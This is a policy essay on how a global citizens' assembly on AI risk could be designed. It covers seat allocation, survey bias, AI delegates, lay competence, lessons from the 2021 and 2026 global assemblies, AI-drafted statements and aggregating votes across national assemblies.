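The usual argument for consulting the whole world is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, defends a very broad version that includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. Since almost anything could come up, he concludes that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything. He accepts that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people's sympathies are so limited.

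Goodin adds that including unaffected people does no harm, because if people vote on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. This does not apply to an assembly. Unlike an electorate, it has a limited number of seats, so each one that goes to an unaffected person is lost to somebody with something at stake. Goodin's version also can't help decide which questions a town may settle alone, because it gives everyone a vote on the town's questions too.

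A rival principle gives a say only to people whom a government can command. Fung and Gray trace it to Locke and Rousseau in *The All-Affected Principle*. An American regulator can command developers in California but not a farmer in Kenya, who might still die because of a model it approved, so the all-affected principle fits catastrophic risk better. The rival principle also gives no guidance to the founders of an advisory commission, because such a commission commands nobody.

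Robert Dahl, a leading democratic theorist of the last century, thought the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw that it could extend voting rights across borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections.

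In 1999 Dahl argued that international organisations cannot be democratic. Citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in a well-run democracy, and an international body is a further step away from them. Few voters follow how officials bargain there, and they cannot vote those officials out.

Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), reply that sceptics like Dahl make three mistakes. The sceptics assume that democracy needs unrestricted national sovereignty, although a country that signs a treaty gives up some of its own freedom in return for influence over its neighbours' policies. They compare international bodies with an idealised picture of domestic politics. And they equate democracy with direct participation, although democracies also rely on courts and central banks to protect minorities and resist special interests.

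This is a good defence of joining international bodies because it shows that they can improve democracy at home, but it does not refute Dahl, since they might do so without being democratic themselves. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, offers a different reply, that votes for all came late in the history of national democracy, long after limits on arbitrary rule and some duty on rulers to account for themselves. A global commission that got AI developers to explain their decisions publicly could be a similar early step.

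Dahl was probably right that no global assembly will be democratic in the way a parliament can be. Such an assembly could still advise, provided that its report does not present its conclusions as humanity's decision.

### Six rules for sharing out seats

| Rule | In its favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one seat | Governments are used to it, and they have to carry out any agreement | The 97 smallest UN members are a majority with less than 5% of the world's people |
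| Population | Every person counts equally | Two countries take a third of the seats and most get none |
| Stake or exposure | Those with most to lose have most say | Somebody has to measure the stakes |
| Capability | Includes those who can build the systems or stop them | The people creating a risk also judge it |
| Organised groups | They have knowledge, staff and staying power | Nobody speaks for people who belong to no group |
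| Lottery | Nobody can buy a seat or campaign for one | Members answer to no voters, and small groups drop out by chance |

The lottery picks individuals, so it can be combined with most of the other methods. For example, a commission could set Brazil's number of seats by population and fill them by lottery.

Giving each state one seat represents governments better than it represents people. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism* (2009) points out that the members of international bodies differ vastly in population and are usually not all democracies. The European Parliament compromises between equal seats for each state and seats in proportion to population. Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta but 16 times as many seats, 96 to 6.

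Allocating representation by stake is the most attractive rule in principle. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a version in which a person's voting weight rises with how much the decision affects them compared with others. If the danger is that an AI system kills everyone, stakes are roughly equal and the rule gives much the same result as allocating by population, although a strict calculation would favour the young, who have more years to lose. For lost jobs or surveillance, the stakes differ, but whoever measures them largely decides the outcome. Angell and Huseby also discuss a proposal that avoids this measurement by giving everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they choose. An assembly could adapt this by giving each member 100 points to divide among the items on its agenda.

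Participation in AI governance currently resembles selection by capability, though nobody has formally adopted that rule. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites UN figures on seven major AI governance initiatives. Seven of the 193 member states took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none.

Organised groups already hold seats in one UN agency. Each country sends four delegates to the International Labour Organization's annual conference, two representing the government, one representing employers and one representing workers. Members of unions and employers' federations can replace their leaders, but many AI campaign groups have no members with that power. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting after the UN's July Dialogue in Geneva asked what including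 affected communities would require beyond symbolic participation.

### A hundred seats for 8.2 billion people

Suppose an assembly has 100 seats, as the 2021 Global Assembly on climate did, and draws its members at random from the whole world. Each seat would represent about 82 million people. On average, India would get about 18 seats, China about 17 and the United States about four.

Only about 19 countries have at least 82 million people, so most countries can expect less than one seat. Britain, with 69 million people, would have no member in about 43% of draws. Vanuatu, whose government backed the Global Citizens' Assembly, has about 330,000 people and would get a member in roughly one of every 250 assemblies.

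The same arithmetic applies to any small group. If a group makes up 0.1% of humanity, about 8.2 million people, the chance that 100 random draws include none of its members is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The assembly would need about 3,000 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

### What stratification repairs

Stratification adjusts the lottery so that the members match the population on chosen traits. It works well for large groups. A simple lottery for 100 people would select fewer than 40 women or fewer than 40 men about once in 28 draws, and a quota prevents this. Regional quotas can likewise ensure that West Africa is not left out. The UN's scientific panel similarly balances its experts by region.

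A quota that guarantees seats to small groups has to give them more than their share by population. The Pacific island states together have some 13 million people, enough for about a sixth of a seat, so guaranteeing them one member gives them about six times their share. That may well be justified, but it is a decision about who matters for the subject, and the organisers should explain it instead of presenting the assembly as a proportional sample of the world's population.

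The quotas may also use the wrong traits. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, showed British respondents pairs of invented assembly members and asked which would represent them better. Respondents cared about age, sex and region, but more about shared politics. For an assembly on climate, they also gave more weight to a member's concern about climate change than to any demographic trait.

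The researchers then drew panels from 1,151 of their respondents, treating them as a pool of volunteers. Panels with demographic quotas matched the pool's spread of concern about climate no better than simple random draws did, even when the quotas also covered political party. Only a quota for climate concern itself made a large difference. Organisers of an assembly on AI should therefore ask volunteers how worried they are about AI, and choose a panel whose answers match those in a good survey of the population.

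Quotas can't make an assembly match the public on every trait. Two sexes, four age groups, five regions, three levels of education and four levels of worry about AI already make 480 combinations, too many for an assembly with 100 seats. Quotas also can't bring in people who never reply, such as the nine in ten who ignored the letters from the Swiss assembly on AI.

A survey can misrepresent the public even when its respondents are carefully matched to the population. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a 2024 survey of 60,000 American adults whose organisers had matched respondents to the population on traits such as sex and race. Before any correction from the election results, the survey underestimated Donald Trump's vote in every state, because his supporters were less likely to take part than similar people who opposed him. In Texas, the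 4,222 respondents gave an estimate of his vote no more accurate than a random sample of 19 would have given.

### A billion replies

Landemore's plan would begin with a consultation through chatbots that have about a billion users each. Even a very large number of replies would not necessarily come close to the truth.

Suppose that humanity is evenly split on whether to ban some kind of AI, and that supporters of the ban are twice as likely to answer as opponents. The replies would then split 67% to 33% in favor of the ban. In general, if a share *p* of people hold a view and they are *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else, the view's share of the replies is *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). This share does not depend on the number of replies. Even if three quarters of humanity answered, including every supporter and half the opponents, the result would still be 67% to 33%.

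More replies reduce only the random error. With a billion replies, the usual margin of error would be about 0.003 percentage points, but the estimate would still be off by 17 points, which is about the typical error of a random sample of nine people.

A survey error of this size occurred in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, while a panel of about 1,000 people was off by about four. The panel's organisers had recruited by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to people with no internet at home.

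Bradley and colleagues use an exact formula for the error, in which *N* is the population and *n* the number of replies:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × *σ*

Here *σ* measures how much people differ on the question, and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. Random sampling keeps *ρ* very close to zero. Without it, even a tiny *ρ* can cause a large error. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to its interviews, and 80,508 people accepted. If *ρ* were only 0.001 on an evenly split question, their answers would misstate the world's opinion by about 16 percentage points.

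The consultation would also miss everyone who is offline, which ITU (2025) estimates is about 2.2 billion people. Developing Telecoms reports that 94% of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 23% in low-income ones. If a billion people replied and 60% of them backed a limit on AI, support among humanity as a whole could be anywhere from 7% to 95%, because the views of the other 7.2 billion would be unknown.

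Reporting regions separately, as Landemore suggests, helps only if the same kinds of people reply in each. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), which covers a worldwide survey of Facebook users, suggests that such surveys can still reveal differences between groups. But Bradley and colleagues found that the big surveys ranked American states inaccurately in March 2021 and much more accurately by May. Chatbot users are probably less typical of the population in a poor country than in a rich one, so regional comparisons would need checking too.

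A model then has to summarise the replies. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist of 25 leading models. Their outputs often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries, and tended to cover a narrower range of moral views than exists worldwide. The summary could therefore move the result further from public opinion, and it would be hard to tell how far.

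Pollsters can sometimes correct a biased survey. Chooi used the bias in a 2016 survey to adjust one from 2024, which cut the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5. This was possible because the bias could be measured against an election result. There is no equivalent result for what humanity thinks about AI, so the organisers of a consultation would need to create a benchmark, such as by asking the same questions in person to random samples of 1,000 people in 30 varied countries.

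A billion conversations could still be very useful for collecting ideas, because a good objection is worth having even if it comes from a single, unusual user. But it would be a mistake to report percentages from those conversations.

### Sending an AI delegate

Some researchers would let an AI agent speak for each person so that far more people could take part. Habermolt, a public platform for this, appeared in 2026. *Habermolt* (2026) acknowledges the old problem with delegation, that someone else decides for the people concerned.

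*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could represent people, using 746 participants who had to divide a budget for AI safety among four priorities. Participants tried three methods: speaking for themselves in a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget. Most preferred to speak for themselves. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single AI and speaking for themselves. People also changed their minds more when they took part directly, which is much of the point of deliberation.

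In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the budget if they were instructed to write at length or be less cooperative, or if they spoke later. Influence also depended on the model, with agents based on Claude having the most and those based on Mistral's model the least. Giving each person one agent therefore does not give everyone equal influence. Organisers who used agents would have to give everyone the same model and limits, and even then people who were good at writing instructions would have an advantage.

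### People whom the usual rules miss

**People under censorship.** About 17 of the 100 seats would go to China. Keohane and colleagues argue that people cannot form and express their views confidently without free speech and a free press. A member from a heavily censored country may never have heard the case against their government's AI policy and, if they do hear it, may be afraid to repeat it at home.

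According to an argument published by the Carnegie Council, regimes that violate human rights lower the authority of the organisations they join. That is a reason to be wary of seating such governments, but excluding their citizens too would deny a voice abroad to people who already lack one at home. Members picked by the government would in effect represent it, and emigrants, though freer to talk, chose to leave and may differ from those who stayed. It is best to recruit members independently and let them use aliases. If that proves impossible, the organisers should leave the seats empty and explain why in the report.

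**Indigenous peoples.** The UN estimates that there are about 476 million indigenous people, enough for six seats, but they belong to more than 5,000 peoples. A lottery also conflicts with the UN's 2007 declaration on their rights, which gives them the right to take part in decisions through representatives they choose by their own procedures. An assembly can't seat a delegation from every people, but it could invite indigenous organisations to choose a few delegates, who would give evidence and attach their own statement to the report.

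**Children.** Nearly 30% of humanity is under 18, and most assemblies leave them out without comment. Goodin largely accepts parents as stand-ins because they know their children and usually wish them well, though he suspects grandparents would be more disinterested. Children can also speak for themselves, as they did in Ireland's 2022 assembly on biodiversity, whose 35 members were aged 7 to 17. A global assembly could consult a similar group on questions such as AI companions and schooling.

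**Future generations.** Guardians work less well for people not yet born. Goodin calculates that if everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, each of us will have 256 descendants in the generation living 300 years from now. The correct figure is 1,024, from ten doublings, which strengthens his point that nobody can feel a parent's concern for so many strangers. He prefers a law that sets out duties to the future and a commissioner who can complain when the state breaks them.

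Goodin notes that a majority can always ignore such a commissioner or abolish the post. Israel's parliament created such a post in 2001, appointed no successor when the first term ended in 2006, and later abolished it.

Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that leaving out distant generations violates the all-affected principle, because we cannot affect them. One argument for this is that a major policy changes who meets whom, and so who is born. The people who grow up under it would not otherwise have existed, so it has not made them worse off. Even if that is right about the principle, it is a poor reason to ignore the future, because a world in which a few people hold permanent power through AI would be bad to live in, whoever was born into it.

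An assembly can at least have some members argue for future people. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, and their priorities differed noticeably from those of residents planning for the present. A global assembly could give ten members that role for a day, though they would have to guess what people in 2060 will want, as would anyone else representing them.

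A few philosophers ask whether AI systems might deserve a say. In *The Boundary Problem*, a collection on who belongs in a democratic electorate, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg explore three kinds of condition for inclusion: whether a system can be harmed or benefited, whether it can act as an agent, and how it relates to the other members. A commission on AI risk might hear evidence on this question, but giving a seat to a system whose makers are under investigation would in practice give those makers another seat.

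### Can lay members judge technical risk?

The most common objection to citizens' assemblies on AI is that their members are not competent. It can be put like this:

1. Whether people could lose control of an AI system is a technical question.
2. Most people chosen by lot know little about it.
3. A few days of teaching cannot change that, and leaves them dependent on their teachers.
4. A mistake could harm people far outside the assembly.
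5. Therefore experts should make the judgement.

In earlier work, Landemore defends lay groups by arguing that people who think differently notice different things, so a varied group can outperform a smaller group of experts. Anthis and colleagues cite the philosopher Jonathan Benson's reply that this benefit diminishes as problems become larger and more complex. His objection would apply strongly to loss of control over AI, which is among the largest and most complex problems.

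The Condorcet jury theorem, an older mathematical result, helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question with two possible answers, and each has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if each person's chance falls to 45%. Adding voters therefore makes the majority more likely to be right only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

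Members' errors also have to be independent, but in an assembly they are not, because everyone hears the same witnesses. The choice of witnesses therefore matters more than the number of members. If there is a 20% chance that the briefing misleads nearly everybody, adding members can't raise the assembly's accuracy much above 80%.

The evidence from practice is mixed. The residents who reviewed genetic research in Cambridge impressed scientists on both sides, but they had months to consider a single laboratory. Landemore points to company projects, including two Meta forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants from several countries. Participants discussed matters such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. The forums show that ordinary people can discuss what they want from AI, but nobody tested whether the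 participants could judge whether a safeguard would work.

The weakest step is from 4 to 5. Experts on AI risk disagree by a factor of 200 even after weeks of debate, so deferring to them means choosing which ones to believe. Experts also have no special insight into how much risk other people should accept.

Organisers should therefore ask the assembly how much risk it would accept. Members could decide whether to allow a system with large medical benefits if the chance of catastrophe were one in 100, one in 1,000, or only one in a million. They would still need to understand what the catastrophe involves and who would get the benefits. But they wouldn't have to settle the experts' dispute, and their answer would remain useful when the experts' estimates changed.

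Organisers can also test how much the witnesses influence the members. They could split the 100 people into two matched groups of 50, and let specialists who disagree about the danger each choose the witnesses for one group. If both groups arrived at similar thresholds, governments could take the result more seriously. If one group accepted a hundred times as much risk as the other, the difference would probably be due to the choice of witnesses.

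## Running one deliberation in many countries

Once chosen, an assembly's members have to understand the same question, hear the same evidence and agree on a text, often without sharing a language. Organisers have tried three ways of doing this worldwide.

World Wide Views held the same one-day meeting in many countries at once. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, coordinated the meetings, and national partners raised money for their own. In September 2009, about 4,000 people in 38 countries watched the same videos, talked at tables and voted on the same multiple-choice questions about the coming Copenhagen climate summit. Around nine in ten thought it urgent to reach a deal there. Some 10,000 people in 76 countries took part in a second round in June 2015, before the Paris summit. Everyone could speak their own language, and the results were easy to compare.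 But participants never heard from people in other countries, and they couldn't vote for an option the organisers had left out.

The Global Assembly of 2021 brought 100 people from 49 countries together by video call in a single assembly on climate. Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues describe it as the first citizens' assembly on a global scale. The Global Citizens' Assembly of 2026 followed the same model for food and climate. Patel and Wilson had expected it to start work on AI early that year, but it took up food instead.

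Meta's forums used a third format, the deliberative poll. Participants answer a survey, discuss the subject in small online groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Because they don't write anything together, thousands of people can take part.

| Attempt | Participants | Countries | Time for each person | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Wide Views, 2009 | About 4,000 | 38 | One day | Votes on fixed questions |
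| World Wide Views, 2015 | About 10,000 | 76 | One day | Votes on fixed questions |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 | 49 | 68 hours | A declaration |
| Meta forum on virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 | 32 | Hours | Surveys before and after |
| Meta forums on AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each | Several | Hours | Surveys before and after |
| Global Citizens' Assembly, 2026 | 105 | More than 60 | 42 hours | 22 "calls to action" |

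The closest precedent by subject, a proposed global assembly on genome editing, did not meet on schedule. In 2020 the political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed in *Science* that at least 100 lay people from around the world should deliberate on the technology, with national assemblies feeding into their work. An Australian jury met in 2021 and a British one in 2022. Most of the British members voted to ask the government to consider allowing the editing of embryos for serious genetic conditions. But all the British members had personal or family experience of such conditions, so their votes could not be combined with those of a cross-section of another country's public. National bodies meant to feed a global one need common recruitment rules before the first of them meets.

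*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of what goes wrong. The evaluators interviewed members and staff, surveyed members and read transcripts of the 2021 discussions. Nicole Curato had chaired an advisory committee of the assembly, but the evaluation is frank about the assembly's failures. The interviewers concentrated on disadvantaged members, who probably had more trouble than the average member.

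### Writing the question

The 2021 members considered how humanity can "address the climate and ecological crisis in a fair and effective way". A committee of nine experts chose the wording, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*. The committee also decided to focus on what could happen within five years.

Those choices narrowed the discussion. Curato and colleagues found that members talked a lot about cutting emissions and little about adapting to floods and droughts, although many of them already lived with both. In the discussions they analysed, nobody made a deep critique of capitalism or denied climate change, though 32% of the members had answered "no" when recruiters asked whether climate change was a global crisis. Recruiting sceptics evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone will hear a sceptical argument, though some of the 32% may not have known enough to answer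 the question.

Organisers can check for this problem by listing the main positions in the public debate beforehand and then looking for them in the transcripts of the first few sessions. If one is missing, they can still invite a witness who holds it.

The 2026 question was better. It asked what changes, "if any", people should make to the food system, and it covered the effects of climate change as well as the causes.

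A question about AI can prejudge the answer in a similar way. If organisers ask how AI systems should reflect public values, they assume that companies will build the systems. Connected by Data's *Nine considerations for effective global deliberation on AI* (2023) describes an alternative that emphasises regulating the economic and technological setting in which the systems operate. It also warns that a focus on the most advanced AI can distract from ordinary uses of data that affect people just as much. An assembly on catastrophic risk has to accept that drawback, but its organisers should state it in the invitation.

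One possible wording of the question is "Under what conditions, if any, should anyone build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and who should decide whether those conditions have been met?" Organisers should have it translated into each language and then back into English by somebody who has not seen the original. This can reveal whether a translation has dropped "if any", which would leave some members answering a different question.

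### Finding people near a point on a map

The 2021 organisers had no world register to draw names from, so they chose locations first. A computer picked 100 points at random, weighted by population density. A local organisation near each point, called a community host, was to find four to six candidates within 200 kilometres. From the resulting pool of 675 people, a second lottery picked one member for each point so that the whole group matched the world population on age, sex, education and other traits.

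The weakest step in the selection was the host's choice of candidates, which came between the two lotteries. The assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts* told hosts to recruit in the street or by knocking on doors. During the pandemic, many could do neither. One host in Latin America said nobody there would approach strangers in the street, because any of them might be a criminal. In authoritarian countries, it was hard to ask random people to join a political event. Many hosts turned to people they knew, and some members described their host as a friend, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation.

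Auditors can detect whether hosts recruited people they already knew by asking each member how they first met their host. In 2026 hosts looked for five to ten candidates instead, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, but a longer list doesn't stop hosts from choosing acquaintances. It would be better to pay local survey firms to visit randomly chosen households where that is safe, and to report the places where it was not.

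The invitation can put people off. Participants in Connected by Data's March 2026 workshop pointed out that the word "citizen" can seem to exclude immigrants and refugees.

Of the 100 members who started the 2021 Global Assembly, 98 finished, according to its facilitation guide. Each received $600, which was generous where people earn less than $10 a day and modest elsewhere. Members in war zones or places without reliable power had to spend some of it on equipment or a safe room. Organisers can keep the fee equal and pay such expenses separately.

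### Briefing and interpretation

The 2021 members received an information booklet drawn mostly from UN scientific reports. Some organisers wanted more pictures and animation, but the booklet stayed as text because text was easier to translate and there was no time left to debate the format. Many members had no time to read it, so some facilitators spent much of a session reading it aloud, and the session became a lesson instead of a discussion.

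Members used at least 13 languages, and 64% needed an interpreter. The quality of interpretation varied a lot. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed that the man interpreting for a woman in the group was giving opinions she had not expressed. More often, interpreters reduced a member's long remarks to one sentence. English speakers seemed more confident and tended to dominate.

Even perfect interpretation takes time. Suppose five members have two hours for discussion in a three-hour session. If an interpreter repeats every remark after the speaker, the members have only one hour to speak, or 12 minutes each. Simultaneous interpretation avoids most of that loss but requires more skilled people and a better connection.

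Curato and colleagues suggest holding some sessions among people who share a language, with interpretation only for observers and the final plenary. That would help with AI, where even the English terms are confusing. Most people take "agent" to mean a spy or an estate agent, and each interpreter would have to choose a word for it. Organisers should agree on a glossary in every language and have a second interpreter check a random sample of the recordings each week. If the checks find that an interpreter regularly shortens or softens one member's views, that member needs a new interpreter.

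### Small groups and expert hearings

The 2021 members did most of their work in groups of four to six. Curato and colleagues found that the members learned a lot but deliberated less. Members compared the assembly to a classroom and treated the facilitators as teachers. A facilitator complained that when people were asked what they thought, they repeated the booklet in slightly different words.

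Politeness was the other obstacle. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to bring up a Chinese-owned coal plant on their home island but kept quiet because the group included a Chinese member. An assembly on AI would face the same difficulty whenever Americans and Chinese discussed whose companies were taking the greater risk. Facilitators could collect written objections from members privately before each discussion and read them out without names.

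The timetable also created less obvious barriers. Plenary sessions began at noon UTC on Saturdays, which in December is 4 a.m. in California and 8 p.m. in Beijing. Small groups mostly met in the late afternoon or evening. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. In South Asia, one woman's brother-in-law asked her husband why she came home so late. Both women attended, so attendance records alone would not have revealed these problems.

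Experts mostly spoke in recorded videos, which helped people with poor connections, but members could question them at only one plenary. When a member wondered why a witness from the Cook Islands had spoken only about women artisans, nobody in the group could explain, and the discussion stopped there. Another member said they trusted only the experts and facilitators, not what fellow members told them.

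The evaluators propose giving every group a volunteer researcher to look up answers. For AI, each group would need two researchers who disagree about the danger. Members should also practise on a piece of weak evidence before they hear any real witness, so that they get used to questioning experts.

### Drafting by committee

Editors combined the groups' notes into a People's Declaration, which the members amended and approved by majority vote. Its recommendations included action against ecocide, the mass destruction of nature. Members supported this in the name of fairness but did not examine closely how it would work. They also chose the most ambitious path for cutting emissions without much discussion of the trade-offs. This is predictable when drafting is rushed, because it is easier to agree on a principle than on who will pay for it.

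All 22 of the 2026 assembly's calls to action passed with at least 85% support, and support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the process, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). At least one call was quite specific, proposing that three quarters of farm subsidies should reward sustainable practice.

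Rich Wilson, who wrote the article and works for one of the organisers, takes the shift as proof that people reach that position by themselves when they have time and evidence. He may be right, but the shift might also reflect the choice of witnesses, or the politeness that Curato and colleagues saw in 2021. To tell these explanations apart, the organisers would need to hold a secret ballot, put the same questions to a matched group of people who didn't attend, and publish the proposals that failed.

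Agreement usually drops as questions become more specific. In 2023 the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan ran a consultation on how AI should handle subjects where human rights and local customs conflict. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public* reports that 43 of 75 statements in the Taiwanese part won at least 70% agreement, but only two reached 90%. Participants broadly agreed on the agenda, for example on being open about AI's environmental impact, but were significantly divided once they discussed the issues in detail.

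### Letting a model write the draft

AI could take over some of the editors' work. The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. It worked like this:

1. Around five people each wrote a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
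2. A language model wrote many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the statements, and a simulated election picked a winner.
4. The participants read the leading statement and wrote criticisms of it.
5. The model revised the statement in light of the criticisms, and the participants chose between the versions.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were somewhat less divided afterwards. The revised statements also gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its share of the group.

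The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the model would beat a professional mediator. The participants never talked to one another, and they judged whether they liked a statement, not whether it was true. They all wrote in English about British issues. Step 3 would be riskier with members from 60 countries. If the model poorly predicts how a Wayúu farmer in Colombia will rank the drafts, it may discard the one the farmer would have chosen.

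Participants in Anthis and colleagues' later budget experiment were less satisfied with a draft written by a single AI than with speaking for themselves. A single statement can also hide disagreement among participants. Generative social choice, a method Sara Fish and colleagues published in 2023, has a model write several statements so that each sizeable group of participants gets one that represents it.

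An assembly could safely use a model to write competing first drafts overnight, in every member's language. Members should be able to trace each sentence to their comments, and every change should need their approval. If many members say they can't find their own argument in the draft, the human editors should start again from the notes.

### Interviewing 81,000 people

AI also makes it possible to interview huge numbers of people. If each of Anthropic's nearly 81,000 interviews took 15 minutes, one human interviewer working 35 hours a week would have needed about 580 weeks to conduct them all. Unlike multiple-choice surveys, interviews let people raise issues the organisers had not thought of.

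This would be most useful before an assembly meets. Organisers could interview people in many countries, draw up a list of hopes, fears and proposals, and let the members choose the agenda from it. That would address one complaint about the 2021 assembly, where experts set the agenda.

Someone still has to turn the transcripts into a list, and models do not summarise neutrally. Some of the models in The Economist's investigation, which Landemore cites, gave more secular or more individualist answers than any society surveyed. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found that an earlier model's answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the views of its speakers.

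That second result implies that a global assembly cannot get an Indian point of view by translating a prompt into Hindi. But a model that gives secular answers about itself may still summarise a religious person's interview faithfully. To test this, organisers could take 1,000 transcripts at random, have people from the interviewees' own countries list the main points, and count how many the model left out of its summaries. If it omits religious reasons twice as often as economic ones, for example, organisers will know to correct that imbalance.

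### When a developer runs the consultation

A developer that runs a consultation has an interest in the result, and that interest can shape the consultation even without bad faith. The developer can ask what people hope to do with AI instead of whether AI development should slow down. It can interview its own customers, who already like the product enough to use it. Its model summarises the answers, and its staff decide what to publish. In discussing a forum that Meta commissioned, Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* warns that competition and profit can crowd out the concerns of ordinary people.

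The 2021 Global Assembly promised its hosts that governments and funders would have "absolutely no influence over the process." A developer can't make that promise about a consultation it runs itself, but it could pay for one and hand control to an independent body. That body would write the questions, hold the transcripts, and have models from at least three companies summarise them. The developer would see the findings on the same day as everyone else.

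The developer would probably object, fairly, that the transcripts contain private conversations. The independent body could remove names, publish only what each person had agreed to, and let approved researchers read the rest in a secure room. If the developer also insists on approving the questions, the conveners should turn down its money.

### Three assemblies and a pause

World Wide Views could easily add up its results because everyone answered the same separate questions. Answers are harder to add up when one is supposed to follow from the others.

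Suppose three national assemblies consider whether developers should pause the most advanced AI projects. Each will support a pause only if it thinks the risk is serious and that a pause would reduce it.

| Assembly | The risk is serious | A pause would reduce it | Therefore pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

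Every assembly is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for a pause, and a majority also rejects the pause. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can always avoid it if the rule accepts any consistent set of votes, counts all voters equally, and decides every statement by the same method, using only the votes on that statement.

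The dilemma can arise from ordinary votes. Suppose that a share *p* of a large number of assemblies accepts each reason, and that accepting one makes an assembly neither more nor less likely to accept the other. Then *p*² of them accept both and so back the pause. Majorities will back both reasons but not the pause whenever *p* is between 50% and about 71%. With three reasons, the upper limit rises to about 79%, so the dilemma is more likely when an argument has more reasons.

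There are several ways out:

| Rule | Result here | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the reasons and derive the conclusion | Pause | Only one assembly wanted it |
| Vote on the conclusion alone | No pause | The two opponents have incompatible reasons |
| Vote in a fixed order, with earlier results binding later ones | Depends on the order | Whoever sets the order can decide the outcome |
| Adopt or reject a statement only with more than two thirds | No decision on anything | Developers can carry on as before |
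| Choose the consistent set of answers closest to all the votes | A three-way tie | Needs a further rule to break ties |

Voting on the reasons provides an explanation for the conclusion, but it also rewards dishonesty. If Assembly B believes the risk is serious but votes "no" on that question, the first reason fails by two votes to one and B gets the outcome it wanted.

The two-thirds rule prevents a contradiction. A consistent member can accept at most two of the three statements "the risk is serious", "a pause would reduce it" and "do not pause", so the three can't all win more than two thirds of the votes. But the rule may settle very little.

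The closest-set rule measures distance by how many votes would have to change. Adopting A's, B's or C's answers for everyone would in each case change four of the nine votes.

The best way out is to ask each assembly whether there should be a pause if the risk is serious and a pause would reduce it. All three would say yes, because they disagree only about the facts. B doubts that a pause would reduce the risk, and C doubts that the risk is serious. A convener could therefore report unanimous support for the conditional statement, ask a scientific panel to assess the two factual claims, and publish all nine original votes. This doesn't help if the assemblies also disagree about the conditional statement, but governments need to know about that disagreement.

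Asking for a number avoids the dilemma too. Suppose A would accept a one-in-100 chance of catastrophe in return for the benefits, B one in 10,000, and C only one in a million. A majority would then want a pause if the risk were above one in 10,000 and would accept any lower risk. When answers lie on a single scale, majority views are always consistent and follow the middle answer.

### Publishing the result

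Members of the 2021 assembly wrote the first version of their declaration in the last ten days of October, just in time for the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. They approved the final version on 18 December, five weeks after the summit closed. No public body had commissioned the assembly, so nobody had agreed in advance to consider either version. Some facilitators did not know what would happen to the declaration after it was read out at the summit.

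The organisers chose this independence because they wanted to build citizens' power separately from that of institutions, according to Carnegie Endowment (2023). They also encouraged local groups to hold their own assemblies alongside the main one. But more than a year later, members and hosts were still asking what came next, and the organisers had not decided. An assembly should reserve money for at least a year of follow-up, including a meeting to tell members what became of each recommendation.

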